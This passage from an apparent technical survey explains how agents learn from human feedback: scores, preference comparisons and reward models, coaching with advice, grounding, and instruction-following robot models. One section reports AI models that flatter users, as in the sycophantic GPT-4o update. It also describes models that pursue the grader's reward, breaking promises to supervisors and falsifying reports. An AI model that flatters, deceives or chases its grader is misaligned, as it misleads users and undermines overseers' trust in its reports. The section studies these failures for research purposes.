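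The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this finding is called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. Despite its name, it is evaluative feedback: the person scores actions that the agent has already taken and gives no advice about the next one. COACH treats each score as an estimate of the action's advantage, the quantity that Recap calculates with its value function:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

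Q is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its current policy π afterwards, and V is the expected return if it follows π from the start. A positive advantage therefore means that the action is better than what the agent usually does there. After a score h, COACH changes the policy's parameters θ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, h\, \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid s)$$

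The gradient ∇ log π gives the direction to move the parameters to make the action more probable. A positive score moves them in that direction, a negative score moves them in the opposite direction, and a score of zero leaves them unchanged. Suppose the agent gives each of the four moves in a cell a probability of 25%, using one adjustable number per move, and α is 1. A score of +1 for going up raises the probability of that move to 48%, and a score of −1 lowers it to 11%. The other three moves split the remaining probability equally.

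If the scores equal the advantages on average, each update follows the gradient of the expected return, and the policy converges to a local optimum. The agent also can't gain by going in circles once it chooses the best action in every state, because no action then has a positive advantage.

People's scores match this description only roughly. If a dog always takes the same indirect route, the advantage of taking it again is zero, but people scored it −18.3. A dog that had got worse should have received the lowest score, but it did not. In the eight-day experiment by Ho and colleagues, trainers gave smaller rewards as their dog improved, but they kept rewarding correct steps after it had mastered the route, when the advantage of those steps would have been zero. The experiments are good evidence that people take the learner's past behaviour into account, but weaker evidence that they do so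 in the way COACH assumes.

How closely the scores fit the algorithm matters. MacGlashan and colleagues used three kinds of computer-generated score in a small grid to compare COACH with TAMER and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises the sum of rewards.

| Kind of score | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward at the goal and a penalty in cells to avoid | Learned the task fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor at first, reasonable once scores could affect earlier actions |
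| Praise for every correct move | Failed by going in circles | Did best, by a small margin | Did well |
| The advantage of each move | Struggled, with 14% of runs still failing after 100 attempts | Failed to improve at all in 29% of runs | Did best |

COACH performed best across the three, though it needed a different setting for the first. It also learned five behaviours in under two minutes each on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew how COACH would respond, so the comparison shows what the algorithm can do with an expert trainer.

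TAMER had trouble partly because it forgot what it had learned. After many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, it predicted a large score for staying still. A single later reward was smaller than that prediction and so lowered it, and the robot drove off just after its trainer had rewarded it for staying. In COACH, by contrast, any positive score makes the action more likely.

The trainer also taught the robot by luring, a technique from animal training that partly avoids the need to wait for good behaviour. A lure works only if the agent has already learned to follow it, so the trainer first taught the robot to follow a pink ball. The trainer then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave it a special score of +4. COACH applies each score to earlier actions as well as recent ones, giving older actions less weight. For ordinary scores the weight halved about every half a second,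 but for the +4 it took nearly four minutes to halve, so the score reinforced the whole journey. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

### Comparisons and reward models

Scoring every action of a robot with many joints is hard, and people may not use a scale consistently. It is often easier to say which of two attempts looks better. In the best-known method of this kind, developed by Paul Christiano and others in 2017 and described by Zhang and colleagues, a person sees two clips of the agent side by side, each one or two seconds long, and picks one. A neural network called a reward model learns from these choices to give a reward r̂ to every state and action. It assumes that the person's preference depends on the total reward in each clip. For clips σ¹ and σ²,

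$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians also use to rank players from match results. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the person's choices as probable as possible. If the model gives a clip a 73% chance of being chosen, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chooses that clip and 1.31 if they choose the other. The agent then uses reinforcement learning with r̂ as its reward.

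The person may need to judge as little as 1% of what the agent does, since the reward model scores the rest. Christiano's method also trains several reward models and has the person compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differ most. But the person must watch two clips for each comparison, and no clip length is obviously right. Shorter clips show more precisely what the person likes, but require more comparisons.

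Because the agent once again maximises a sum of rewards, it can again end up going in loops. A person will prefer a clip of steady progress to a clip of stepping back and forth, so the model learns to give progress the higher total, but the agent may still never finish. Rewards of +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back fit these choices exactly as well as rewards of 0 and −1.5, because subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount. With +1 and −0.5 the agent circles outside the goal, whereas with 0 and −1.5 it loses points on every lap. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't distinguish these two cases, so the designer has to fix the level of the rewards in some other way, such as including clips of different lengths.

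### Agents that learn to please the scorer

A reward model estimates what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of the wrong things. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

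The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training as an extra reward. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI concluded that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal and that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". TAMER's premise was that a scorer has already thought about an action's long-term effects, but someone who presses thumbs-up as soon as they have read an answer can't yet know whether the advice was any good.

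More scores of the same kind didn't reveal the problem. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but OpenAI released the update partly because it had done well in trials comparing it with the old version on real users. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI says the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Its account is a diagnosis made afterwards rather than a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show whether giving the ratings less weight would have been safe.

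GPT-4o might just have picked up a habit of flattery. More generally, a model might learn to work out what its scorer wants, whatever that is, and supply it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and describes a way to measure it. The scorer in that paper is an automated grader, but the same question applies to a model trained on human scores.

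A model that acts to please its grader and a model that acts as its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers change what the model has learned about the grader. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards a certain coding style and company leaders who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same tasks, and the difference in how often they use the style measures how far the model follows the grader's preference over the leaders'. The documents have to include someone who disagrees with the grader, because a model trained only on documents about the grader's preference might use the style because it inferred that users liked it too.

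The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more. Results changed much less for conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and company leaders. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports a clear rise on two of its four main tests and mixed results on the other two, for reasons the researchers don't know.

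The same approach gave more troubling results for honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it then needs to complete its task. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, a late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time. When the preferences were reversed, it did so 9% of the time. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any documents, so the drop to 9% came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. It could keep a promise, and mostly did when it expected a reward. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

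Højmark and colleagues found that the change is not explained by later versions absorbing the documents better, or by their reasoning for longer and so recalling more of them. The much smaller movement in conflicts without the grader supports this finding. They also tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests it did not show the model trained to please users favouring users over the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, since the model it started from already leaned towards the grader. A model trained to cheat on coding tests favoured the grader by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. These results are strong evidence that training on scores can make a model pursue the score, though they do not measure how often a released product behaves this way.

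These problems have different remedies. Circling has the most complete solution, because an agent that treats scores as labels or as advantages has no reason to circle. Neither treatment helps against flattery. If a flattering answer earns a higher score than the model's usual answers, COACH will make it more likely too. The natural remedy for flattery is a grader that marks down answers that please without helping. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised more safeguards for honesty and training techniques that steer the model away from sycophancy.

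Improving the grader helps less with reward-seeking. Even a perfect grader gives full marks to a model that behaves well only to earn them, and the difference between that model and a well-intentioned one appears when no grader is present. Penalising bad behaviour may only teach the model what this particular grader penalises. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against scheming carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. In another technique, *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that the behaviour the grader rewards is acceptable there, so that earning the reward no longer means defying the instructions. This helps in part, but the behaviour can still spread in unwanted ways. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing for reward-seeking at intervals throughout training, which would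 at least warn developers when a model's good scores are no longer evidence of good intentions.

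## Coaching: the human advises what to do next

The idea of coaching an agent is much older than its formal definition, the *coaching-augmented Markov decision process*, which Watkins and colleagues published in 2021. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task like the maze, where the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken.

### The formal definition

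The definition begins with an ordinary problem that has many tasks:

$$\mathcal{M} = (S, A, T, R, \rho, \gamma, p(\tau))$$

S and A are the sets of states and actions, R is the reward function, T gives the probability of each possible next state, and ρ is the distribution of starting states. The discount factor γ and the distribution of tasks p(τ) are the same as before. Coaching adds a set of *coaching functions*, C = {C¹, C², …}, each of which produces one form of advice. In the maze, one function might give the next move and another the next turning. A function can produce advice at every step or only occasionally. In the experiments by Watkins and colleagues, the agent keeps receiving the latest advice until new advice replaces it.

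Training involves two policies:

$$q(a \mid s, \tau, c) \quad \text{and} \quad \pi(a \mid s, \tau)$$

The advised policy q takes the advice c as an input, unlike the unaided policy π. The objective is still to maximize the expected return of π, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The coaching functions do not appear in this objective, so advice is useful only if it makes a good π easier to find.

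The definition does not specify how the agent uses the advice. Watkins and colleagues made the advice an input to the policy. They also tried having the agent predict the advice as a side task, but this did only slightly better than reinforcement learning without advice, and it did not speed up learning for the simulated four-legged robot.

Advice also has to be something the agent could eventually work out for itself. Suppose the goal is behind one of two doors, chosen at random each time, and only the coach knows which. "Take the left door" gets the agent to the goal on this attempt, but the agent can't learn a policy that picks the correct door without advice. In the ordinary maze, the agent knows which cell it is in and which cell it has to reach, so it can learn the right move. When Watkins and colleagues rearranged the walls between attempts, they included a map of the walls in the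 agent's observation.

The notation would allow a coaching function to output a score for the agent's last move, but Watkins and colleagues rule this out in the text. They explain that rewards concern states and actions the agent has already experienced, while coaching concerns what it should do next. To decide whether a kind of help is coaching, one therefore has to ask whether it is advice on what to do from a given state, whether the agent must work out the actions itself, and whether the agent must later manage without it.

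### Forms of advice

Watkins and colleagues test several forms of advice, which would look like this in the eight-by-eight maze:

| Form | Advice in the maze | What the agent has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | "Up", before every move | Which move the word names |
| Direction | "North", before every move | The same here, but for a robot with legs, how to move them so as to travel north |
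| Waypoint | "Go to row 4, column 6" | Where that cell is from here, and the moves that lead to it |
| Offset waypoint | "Go to the cell three up and one to the right of you" | The moves that lead to it |
| Language subgoal | "Go through the gap in the fourth row" | Which gap the words refer to, and the moves that lead through it |

They call advice given at every step low-level and advice given less often high-level. High-level coaching can require much less advice. In BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms with doors and objects, a scripted coach gave waypoints 2 to 20 steps ahead, along with a signal for whether to interact with an object on the way. At an average of 11 steps per waypoint, the 20-move route through the maze would take about two waypoints instead of 20 named moves.

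A coach can also leave part of the choice to the agent. Najar and Chetouani describe a narrow sense of guidance in which the teacher suggests a few of the possible actions, such as "up or right", for the agent to try.

Najar and Chetouani call all of these contextual advice, since "up" is useful only in the cell where the coach gives it. The coach can give general advice, such as "if you reach a dead end, go back to the last junction", before the agent starts, but has to foresee the situations in which it applies and describe them in terms that the agent can detect. Contextual advice is easier to give because the coach doesn't have to describe the situation, but it is also more ambiguous. If the coach says "left" at a junction with a blue door on the left, the agent can't tell from that one word whether to go left at every such junction, to look for blue doors, or to go left only here.

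### From the advice taker to the coached agent

John McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker in *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959). It would draw conclusions from sentences in a formal language and act on them, so that people could improve its behaviour by telling it things, with little knowledge of how it worked inside. One of his reasons was that a machine could in principle try out arbitrary behaviours, but hardly any would be interesting, which is similar to the problem with random search in the maze. McCarthy believed that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it, and he postponed learning from experience until the program could be told things.

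McCarthy also distinguished two ways of instructing a machine. Imperative sentences give orders, such as "go up", and declarative sentences describe the situation, such as "the passage on the left is a dead end". Orders are quicker to carry out and require no previous knowledge. Descriptions let the machine combine new information with its existing knowledge, and the instructor needs to know less about the machine's current state. He wanted a program that people could instruct mainly with descriptions. The advice in the coaching-augmented process consists mostly of orders, which suits an agent that starts with almost no knowledge.

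According to Najar and Chetouani, the first advice taker built was a card-playing program that took advice as concepts, rules and rules of thumb written in computer code. Later researchers combined advice with trial and error. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) had an observer watch an agent learn by Q-learning and occasionally suggest what to do, using a simple programming language. Their system inserted each suggestion into the neural network that the agent used to estimate the value of its actions, and further reinforcement learning refined the suggestion. Good advice raised the agent's expected reward whenever the observer gave it during training, and further advice raised the reward again.

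This is already much like coaching, since the observer says what to do and the agent still chooses its own actions. But the observer had to write in Maclin and Shavlik's programming language, which had a fixed meaning, and the advice became part of the agent. In the 2021 scheme, the agent learns what the advice means, and the advice remains a separate input that the coach can take away. Najar and Chetouani list more than a dozen earlier systems that also learned to interpret text, speech or gestures, although many others relied on meanings that a programmer had fixed.

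### Cases near the boundary

Some kinds of help are hard to classify as either coaching or demonstration. If a coach names every move in the maze, and the policy receives the words as an input and can later do without them, this is coaching, but it saves the person very little effort. Watkins and colleagues found advice at every step about as efficient as demonstrations, because both require one contribution per step. Najar and Chetouani point out that steering a robot with a joystick can be seen as giving it a continuous stream of instructions. However, the operator controls what the robot does, whereas an instructed robot may not follow the instruction. Constant advice is more useful when the person's words describe something other than the robot's basic actions. A person can say "north" at every step to a four-legged robot even if nobody could name the correct force for each of its joints.

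A person who says only "warmer" or "colder" after each move, as in the children's game, is giving evaluative feedback, because they are rating a move the agent has already made. If the agent has only two directions to choose from, "colder" implies that the other is better, but with four it leaves three possibilities. The same word can also be advice if the person says it before the agent moves. For example, if the agent turns to face left and the person says "colder" before it takes the step, they rule out one of the moves it could make next.

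Comments made after the rollout can fall under any of the three schemes. "You got lost near the end" is a score. "At the third junction you should have gone right" is a correction of the kind DAgger collects, so it is imitation learning. "From the third junction, you should have headed for the gap in the fourth row" gives a destination without naming the moves. In the after-the-fact variant that Watkins and colleagues tried, the advised policy turns advice like this into actions, and the unaided policy trains on them. This can reasonably be counted as coaching, because the human says what to do next from the recorded state. But the advice comes too late to change the rollout, so if the agent never left the first corridor, the human can only comment on what it did there.

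A person could also describe what happened, for instance "you reached the top right corner", rather than give a score or advice. The agent can then treat the rollout as a successful attempt at the task described. Watkins and colleagues tried a simple version and found that it performed poorly in all but the simplest settings, though they say a more sophisticated one might work.

### "More" or "less": the corrective COACH

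Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar published a method in 2015 called Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans, or COACH. It has no connection with the later COACH by MacGlashan and colleagues, which learns from scores. In the corrective version, the agent takes an action with a continuous value, such as a steering angle, and the person signals that the value should have been higher or lower. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, turn the signal into a training target:

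$$y = a + h \cdot e$$

Here a is the agent's action, h is +1 for "more" and −1 for "less", and e is a fixed step size. If a car steers 10° to the right in a bend that needs 25°, and e is 5°, then "more" creates a target of 15°. The policy trains on that target by supervised learning. If it reached each target exactly, three corrections would bring it to 25°, even if the person didn't know the correct angle.

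The original method also adjusted how strongly each correction changed the policy. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) explains that the algorithm keeps a running prediction H(s) of the person's correction in each state and uses a learning rate of |H(s)| plus a constant. If the person keeps saying "more" in similar states, H(s) approaches 1 and the changes grow. If the person alternates between "more" and "less", H(s) stays near zero and the changes shrink, which helps the policy settle.

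This can work very well. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues trained a simulated racing car to drive using only the pixels on the screen. The teacher had four signals, each of which could change several controls at once. For example, "forward" meant more acceleration and less braking, and "left" meant steering further left and accelerating less. After about 75 minutes of corrections from an experienced teacher, the car averaged 903 points, where 900 counts as solving the benchmark. The five reinforcement learning results listed for comparison ranged from 343 to 906. The car was trained without a reward, though the teacher's experience probably helped.

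Celemin and colleagues compare such corrections to a football coach telling a player to kick the ball a bit harder, and report that some agents outperformed teachers who could not do the task themselves. The method is close to coaching in what it asks of the person, but the agent learns by imitation. A fixed formula converts the word "more" into an action for the policy to copy, so the policy never has to interpret the word or even receive it as an input. López Bosque (2021), in *Towards Corrective Deep Imitation Learning in Data Intensive Environments*, accordingly classes the method as corrective imitation learning.

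The classification matters in practice because relative corrections go out of date. A target of 15° improves a policy that steers 10°, but training on it again once the policy steers 25° makes the policy worse. López Bosque explains that the deep-network version of the method therefore keeps only a limited number of recent corrections, which increases the risk that the network will forget what it learned earlier. A waypoint does not go out of date, because the gap in the fourth row is the right place to head for however well the agent is doing.

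### "Imitation learning by coaching"

*Imitation Learning by Coaching*, by He, Daumé and Eisner, uses "coaching" in another sense. The coach is an algorithm that supplies actions for the agent to copy, and it sometimes chooses an easier action than the best one. The paper addresses experts who are too good to imitate, either because the agent's policy cannot represent what the expert does or because the expert knows something the agent cannot observe.

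In round i of training, the coach looks at each state the agent visited and picks the action

$$\tilde{\pi}_i(s) = \arg\max_{a}\; \bigl[\lambda_i \cdot \mathrm{score}_{\pi_i}(s,a) - L(s,a)\bigr]$$

L is the action's loss, and the score measures how strongly the agent's current policy favours the action. The number λ sets how much weight the coach gives the score. Suppose the best action has a loss of 0 and a score of 0.1, while a slightly worse one has a loss of 0.3 and a score of 0.6. With λ at 1, the score minus the loss is 0.1 for the best action and 0.3 for the worse one, so the coach shows the worse one. In the experiments, λ shrank to about 37% of its previous value after each round. With λ at 0.37, the totals become 0.04 and −0.08, so the coach shows the best action.

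The test task was to classify items such as handwritten digits, with a penalty for each measurement taken. The expert already knew the correct answer and could choose measurements that confirmed it, which an agent without the answer could not copy. On the digits, DAgger improved sharply in its second round, but the coached agent improved in smaller steps and ended higher. The coached agent did better than DAgger in almost all settings across three datasets, although it remained far worse than the expert. He and colleagues also prove a bound like DAgger's in which the error rate is measured against the easier actions, so it can be small even when no agent could match the expert.

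This is imitation learning by the definition used here, since the agent gets actions to copy and no advice to interpret. The coach must also know the loss of every action and read the agent's preferences, which a human coach cannot do precisely. But adjusting the lesson to the pupil is a large part of ordinary coaching. The coach in Watkins and colleagues' work can do this too, by switching to simpler advice, such as a direction, if the agent gets stuck while following a subgoal.

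### The argument for coaching

Watkins and colleagues argue that coaching can train an agent with less human effort than scoring can. Their case depends on four premises:

1. A score cannot name a better alternative to what the agent did.
2. A piece of advice costs the person little more than a score.
3. An agent can learn to understand advice, and the cost of teaching it can be shared across many tasks.
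4. The behaviour that an agent shows under advice can be made permanent, so that it continues when the coach has gone.

If advice took far more effort to give than a score, its extra content might not justify that effort. If the agent had to learn the meaning of advice afresh for each task, the coach would have to teach it that meaning before teaching the task. And if the behaviour disappeared when the advice stopped, the person would have to keep advising indefinitely. The argument compares coaching with scoring, so it does not by itself show that coaching is better than demonstration, which, unlike a score, names the right action. For that comparison, Watkins and colleagues rely on the claim that a few waypoints are easier to provide than a complete run through the maze.

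### How much a score can convey about alternatives

The premise about alternatives is correct for a single score, and the size of the disadvantage depends on the number of actions. Suppose exactly one of the four moves in a cell is right, and the agent tries them in random order while a trainer marks each one right or wrong. Identifying the right move takes one, two or three marks, and 2.25 on average. The 63 cells of the maze other than the goal would need about 142 marks, compared with 63 pieces of advice. Advice therefore offers a modest saving, which disappears if a piece of advice takes more than 2.25 times as long to give as a mark. With 100 possible steering angles and only one right, the average is about 50 marks, compared with one piece of advice.

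These figures assume that the agent learns nothing about one action from the score of another, but in practice it often does. TAMER, for example, predicts scores even for actions the agent has never tried. If a trainer marks down "left" in ten cells with a wall on the left, the agent can predict a bad score for "left" in the eleventh. A value function learned from rewards can rank untried actions in the same way. An agent that has learned from many scores may therefore know a good deal about the alternatives, but its predictions are reliable only for actions that resemble those it has tried.

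Comparisons are a more direct objection, because a person who prefers a rollout that turned right to one that turned left has named a better alternative to turning left. Well-chosen comparisons can be efficient. If steering gets steadily worse on either side of the best angle, comparing two neighbouring angles shows which side the best one is on, and seven such comparisons are enough to find it among 100. Watkins and colleagues object that each comparison provides only one bit of information. A more serious limitation is that the person can choose the better behaviour only if the agent has already produced it. Celemin and colleagues add that a preference does not identify which decisions made one rollout better, and that the best of one set of rollouts may rank low against later ones.

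Some scores even contain information about direction. In the experiments with the four-legged robot, the programmed reward at each step was mainly the cosine of the angle between the direction the robot had moved and the best direction. A reward of 0.5 means that the robot was 60° off course, to one side or the other. A second reward for a slightly different movement would show which side, so two rewards would be enough to find the best direction exactly. But a standard learning algorithm isn't given the formula behind the reward, and a person would struggle to judge the angles so precisely. The program could calculate this reward only because it already had the best direction, and a person who knew that direction could simply say it.

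Watkins and colleagues therefore state the premise too strongly. More accurately, scores and comparisons give the agent information about behaviour it has already produced, or behaviour much like it, while advice can direct it to something it has never tried. This difference matters a lot when good behaviour is rare, as it is for an agent that searches the maze at random, but matters little when the agent already succeeds in one attempt out of three or four, because a person can then just pick out the successes.

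Advice can convey more than a score, but only if the person knows what the agent should do. Celemin and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred explaining or showing how to do a task over judging how well the agent had done it. They also observe that more informative kinds of feedback require more expertise, so fewer people can give them. Someone who doesn't know the way may still see that the agent is lost and give it a low score, but can't tell it where to go.

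## How an agent learns to understand advice

An untrained agent in the maze receives the advice "up" as an extra input, perhaps the numbers 1, 0, 0, 0, and has to learn to connect it with moving up. Watkins and colleagues call this *grounding*, and their argument for coaching depends on grounding not taking too much effort.

### Rewards for following advice

The method adds the advice to the agent's observation and rewards the agent for following it. At each step, the coach gives a piece of advice c. The agent chooses an action based on the state, the task and the advice, and the coach rewards it if the action follows the advice. The objective is

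$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau),\; a_t \sim q_\phi(\cdot \mid s_t, \tau, c_t)}\left[\sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t, c_t)\right]$$

Here φ stands for the parameters of the advised policy q. This is ordinary reinforcement learning over many tasks, except that the advice c affects both the policy's choice and the reward.

The new reward makes the problem far easier, because the agent can earn it without reaching the goal. An untrained agent that moves at random obeys "up" one time in four, so it earns its first reward after four moves on average, instead of after a trillion rollouts. It also has little to learn, since four words and four moves make only 16 combinations. For next-action advice in BabyAI, Watkins and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, which is enough when the agent can follow each piece of advice in one step.

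The training tasks can be much simpler than the tasks the agent will face later, because they only have to teach it what the advice means. In BabyAI, the agent practised going to objects, picking them up, putting them next to each other and opening doors. The tests included unlocking a door with a key of the same colour and finding a yellow object, although no target in training had been yellow. The other two environments were Point Maze, where the agent steers a moving point to a target, and Ant Maze, where it controls a four-legged robot. The walls in both mazes changed between training attempts, and the tests used new mazes.

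Agents learned the training tasks faster with advice than without it, which is good evidence that they were using it. This was true in Point Maze even though Watkins and colleagues gave the agent without advice more frequent rewards, having found that it learned better that way.

However, the coach in this phase was a computer program. In the mazes, it calculated the shortest route, turned the route into advice, and rewarded the agent for each waypoint it reached. A person would have to give the advice and then judge whether the agent had followed it. Even in the experiments with human coaches, a program had already taught the agents what the advice meant. Grounding took little human time partly because the simulator could supply the right answers, which a real kitchen can't. The effort saved on later tasks also has to make up for the effort spent on grounding, which took four test mazes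 in Point Maze.

### Using simple advice to teach abstract advice

Reinforcement learning worked poorly for some of the more abstract forms of advice. In Ant Maze, for example, the robot barely improved when the advice was the coordinates of a waypoint. To follow "go to row 4, column 6", the robot had to work out where that was relative to its current position and also learn to walk there.

Watkins and colleagues get around this with *bootstrapping*, in which a policy that understands one form of advice produces the data for teaching another. In the eight-by-eight maze, it would work like this:

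1. The agent learns to follow "up", "down", "left" and "right" by reinforcement learning.
2. The coach guides it through training tasks with these words. For each step, the coach also records the abstract advice that applies, such as "go through the gap in the fourth row".
3. A new policy trains on the recorded moves, but receives only the abstract advice as input.

If cˡ is the simple advice and cʰ the abstract advice, the data set D contains a state, an action and both pieces of advice for every step. The new policy, with parameters φ₂, maximises

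$$\mathbb{E}_{(s_t, a_t, c^h_t, \tau) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log q_{\phi_2}(a_t \mid s_t, \tau, c^h_t)\right]$$

This is behavioural cloning with advice as an extra input. The agent provides the demonstrations itself by acting on advice it already understands, so nobody has to operate the robot's legs. The data already contain good moves, so training the new policy doesn't require finding them by trial and error.

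| Environment | Advice used to start bootstrapping | Advice taught from it |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Next action | Offset waypoint, language subgoal |
| Point Maze | Offset waypoint | Direction, compass direction, absolute waypoint |
| Ant Maze | Offset waypoint | Direction, compass direction, absolute waypoint |

Bootstrapping needed much less advice than reinforcement learning from scratch, and it taught the agent to follow forms of advice that reinforcement learning had failed to teach at all. Reinforcement learning was therefore necessary for only one form of advice in each environment. But the new policy copies the old one, including any mistakes the old one makes in following simple advice.

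### Why the form of the advice matters

In both mazes, the starting point was the offset waypoint, which the coach gives only occasionally. Infrequent advice can therefore still be easy to learn. How directly the advice points to an action seems to matter more.

Watkins and colleagues found that agents learned far more easily from offset waypoints, such as "three up and one to the right", than from absolute ones, such as "row 4, column 6". Both contain the same information, because the agent knows its own position and could subtract it to get the offset. Offsets are probably easier because "three up" calls for much the same behaviour wherever the agent is, while "row 4" can mean going up, down or staying in the same row. The eight-by-eight maze has 4,032 combinations of a current cell and a different target cell, but only 224 different offsets between them. A neural network can learn to subtract,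 but with absolute coordinates it has to discover from its rewards that it needs to.

Offsets should also carry over better to larger mazes. An agent that trained only in eight-by-eight mazes has never received "row 12" as advice, but it has often received "three up". The BabyAI experiments applied the same principle to the agent's view of the world, shifting and rotating it so that the agent always appeared in the same place.

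The form of advice can also affect the final policy. In one set of Point Maze experiments on a ten-by-ten maze, unaided policies succeeded 96% of the time after coaching with offset waypoints and 84% after coaching with exact directions, but only 20% after coaching with directions rounded to north, south, east or west. Results with rounded directions varied widely between runs, and all the figures reflect both how well the agent understood the advice and how well it later did without it. Still, 20% is a very low success rate for a simplification that may seem harmless to the person giving the advice.

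An agent needs no more practice to learn from advice given at every step than from occasional advice, and sometimes needs less. A designer has to weigh this advantage against the extra time it takes the coach. Watkins and colleagues acknowledge that finding a suitable form of advice may take some engineering.

### When the agent learns the wrong meaning

Grounding often failed on new tasks, although Watkins and colleagues expected advice to carry over well because it is local. Their expectation was plausible, since a waypoint a few steps away means the same thing in a simple maze and a complicated one. In the 13-by-13 Ant Maze, however, the robot usually failed even with advice, so the coach had few successes from which to train an unaided policy. In BabyAI, about half of the policies that followed high-level advice did poorly on the test tasks. The researchers repaired these policies with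 fewer than 4,000 additional samples from rollouts guided by simpler advice that the agent understood better. This is little data, but the agent still needed further grounding after it encountered the new task.

An agent can also appear to follow advice while responding to something else. Watkins and colleagues give the example of advice to "open the door" when the agent is facing a door. Suppose the coach always gives this advice in that situation during training. An agent that ignores the advice and opens every door it faces will then earn the full reward. The mistake becomes visible only when the coach wants the agent to walk past a door, and by then the coach may be relying on it to follow advice.

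More training of the same kind won't correct this, because the words and the door always appear together. The agent needs to train on situations that look alike but call for different actions depending on the advice. A good test of grounding is therefore to give the agent an instruction that contradicts what it usually does in a familiar situation.

### Learning instructions from recordings

Vision-language-action models can learn to follow instructions without being rewarded for obeying. They start from a network that has already learned from text and images what words such as "carrot" refer to. Researchers then train the network by behavioural cloning on robot demonstrations, each paired with an instruction.

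But such a model learns only the kinds of instruction that appear in its training data. Labels for robot demonstrations usually describe whole tasks, such as "put the carrot in the pot", whereas a coach needs to give instructions for smaller steps. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), Chen, Bhatia and colleagues addressed this by adding new instructions to existing recordings. They used other AI models to find the objects in each video, trace the path of the robot's gripper and divide the task into steps. A language model then described each step in several ways. They obtained 206,000 steps and nearly two million instructions from about 38,000 task labels.

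During training, each frame of a recording comes with one of its instructions, chosen at random. The method resembles bootstrapping, since the recorded actions stay the same and only the instruction attached to them changes. The instructions include:

- steps, such as "reach for the carrot"
- simple movements, such as "move left"
- paths for the gripper to follow across the camera image
- points in the image, such as the place to grasp
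- combinations of these.

A robot may not recognise an unfamiliar object by name but still be able to pick it up if the instruction points to it by giving its position in the image. Pointing also shows which object the coach means when there are several of the same kind. Chen and colleagues found that the best form of instruction depended heavily on the task, so they also let a vision-language model choose the form based on what had happened after earlier instructions. This did considerably better than standard methods. In 2021 the designer chose between offsets and coordinates, but a model that can follow several forms of instruction lets the coach make such choices during the task.

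### π0.7 and spoken coaching

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) applied richer instructions on a much larger scale. The model, which the developers of Recap announced in April 2026, has about five billion parameters. Its training data include demonstrations from many robots, failed attempts, videos of people, and rollouts by earlier models.

Each training example can describe both the overall task, such as "peel vegetables", and the current step, such as "pick up the peeler". It can also give the speed of the attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake. Like Recap's "Advantage: positive", the quality and mistake labels let the model learn from poor attempts without repeating them. When the robot is in use, the model is always given a quality score of 5 and a mistake label of "false". Some examples also include a picture of how the scene should look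 shortly afterwards or at the end of the step. Training randomly leaves out parts of this information so that the model can work without them.

When the robot is in use, a second model can generate these pictures from the current camera view and the instruction, making a new one when the instruction changes or after four seconds. Turning an instruction into a picture is another way to change the form of advice. The picture can show how the robot should hold the handle, which "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify.

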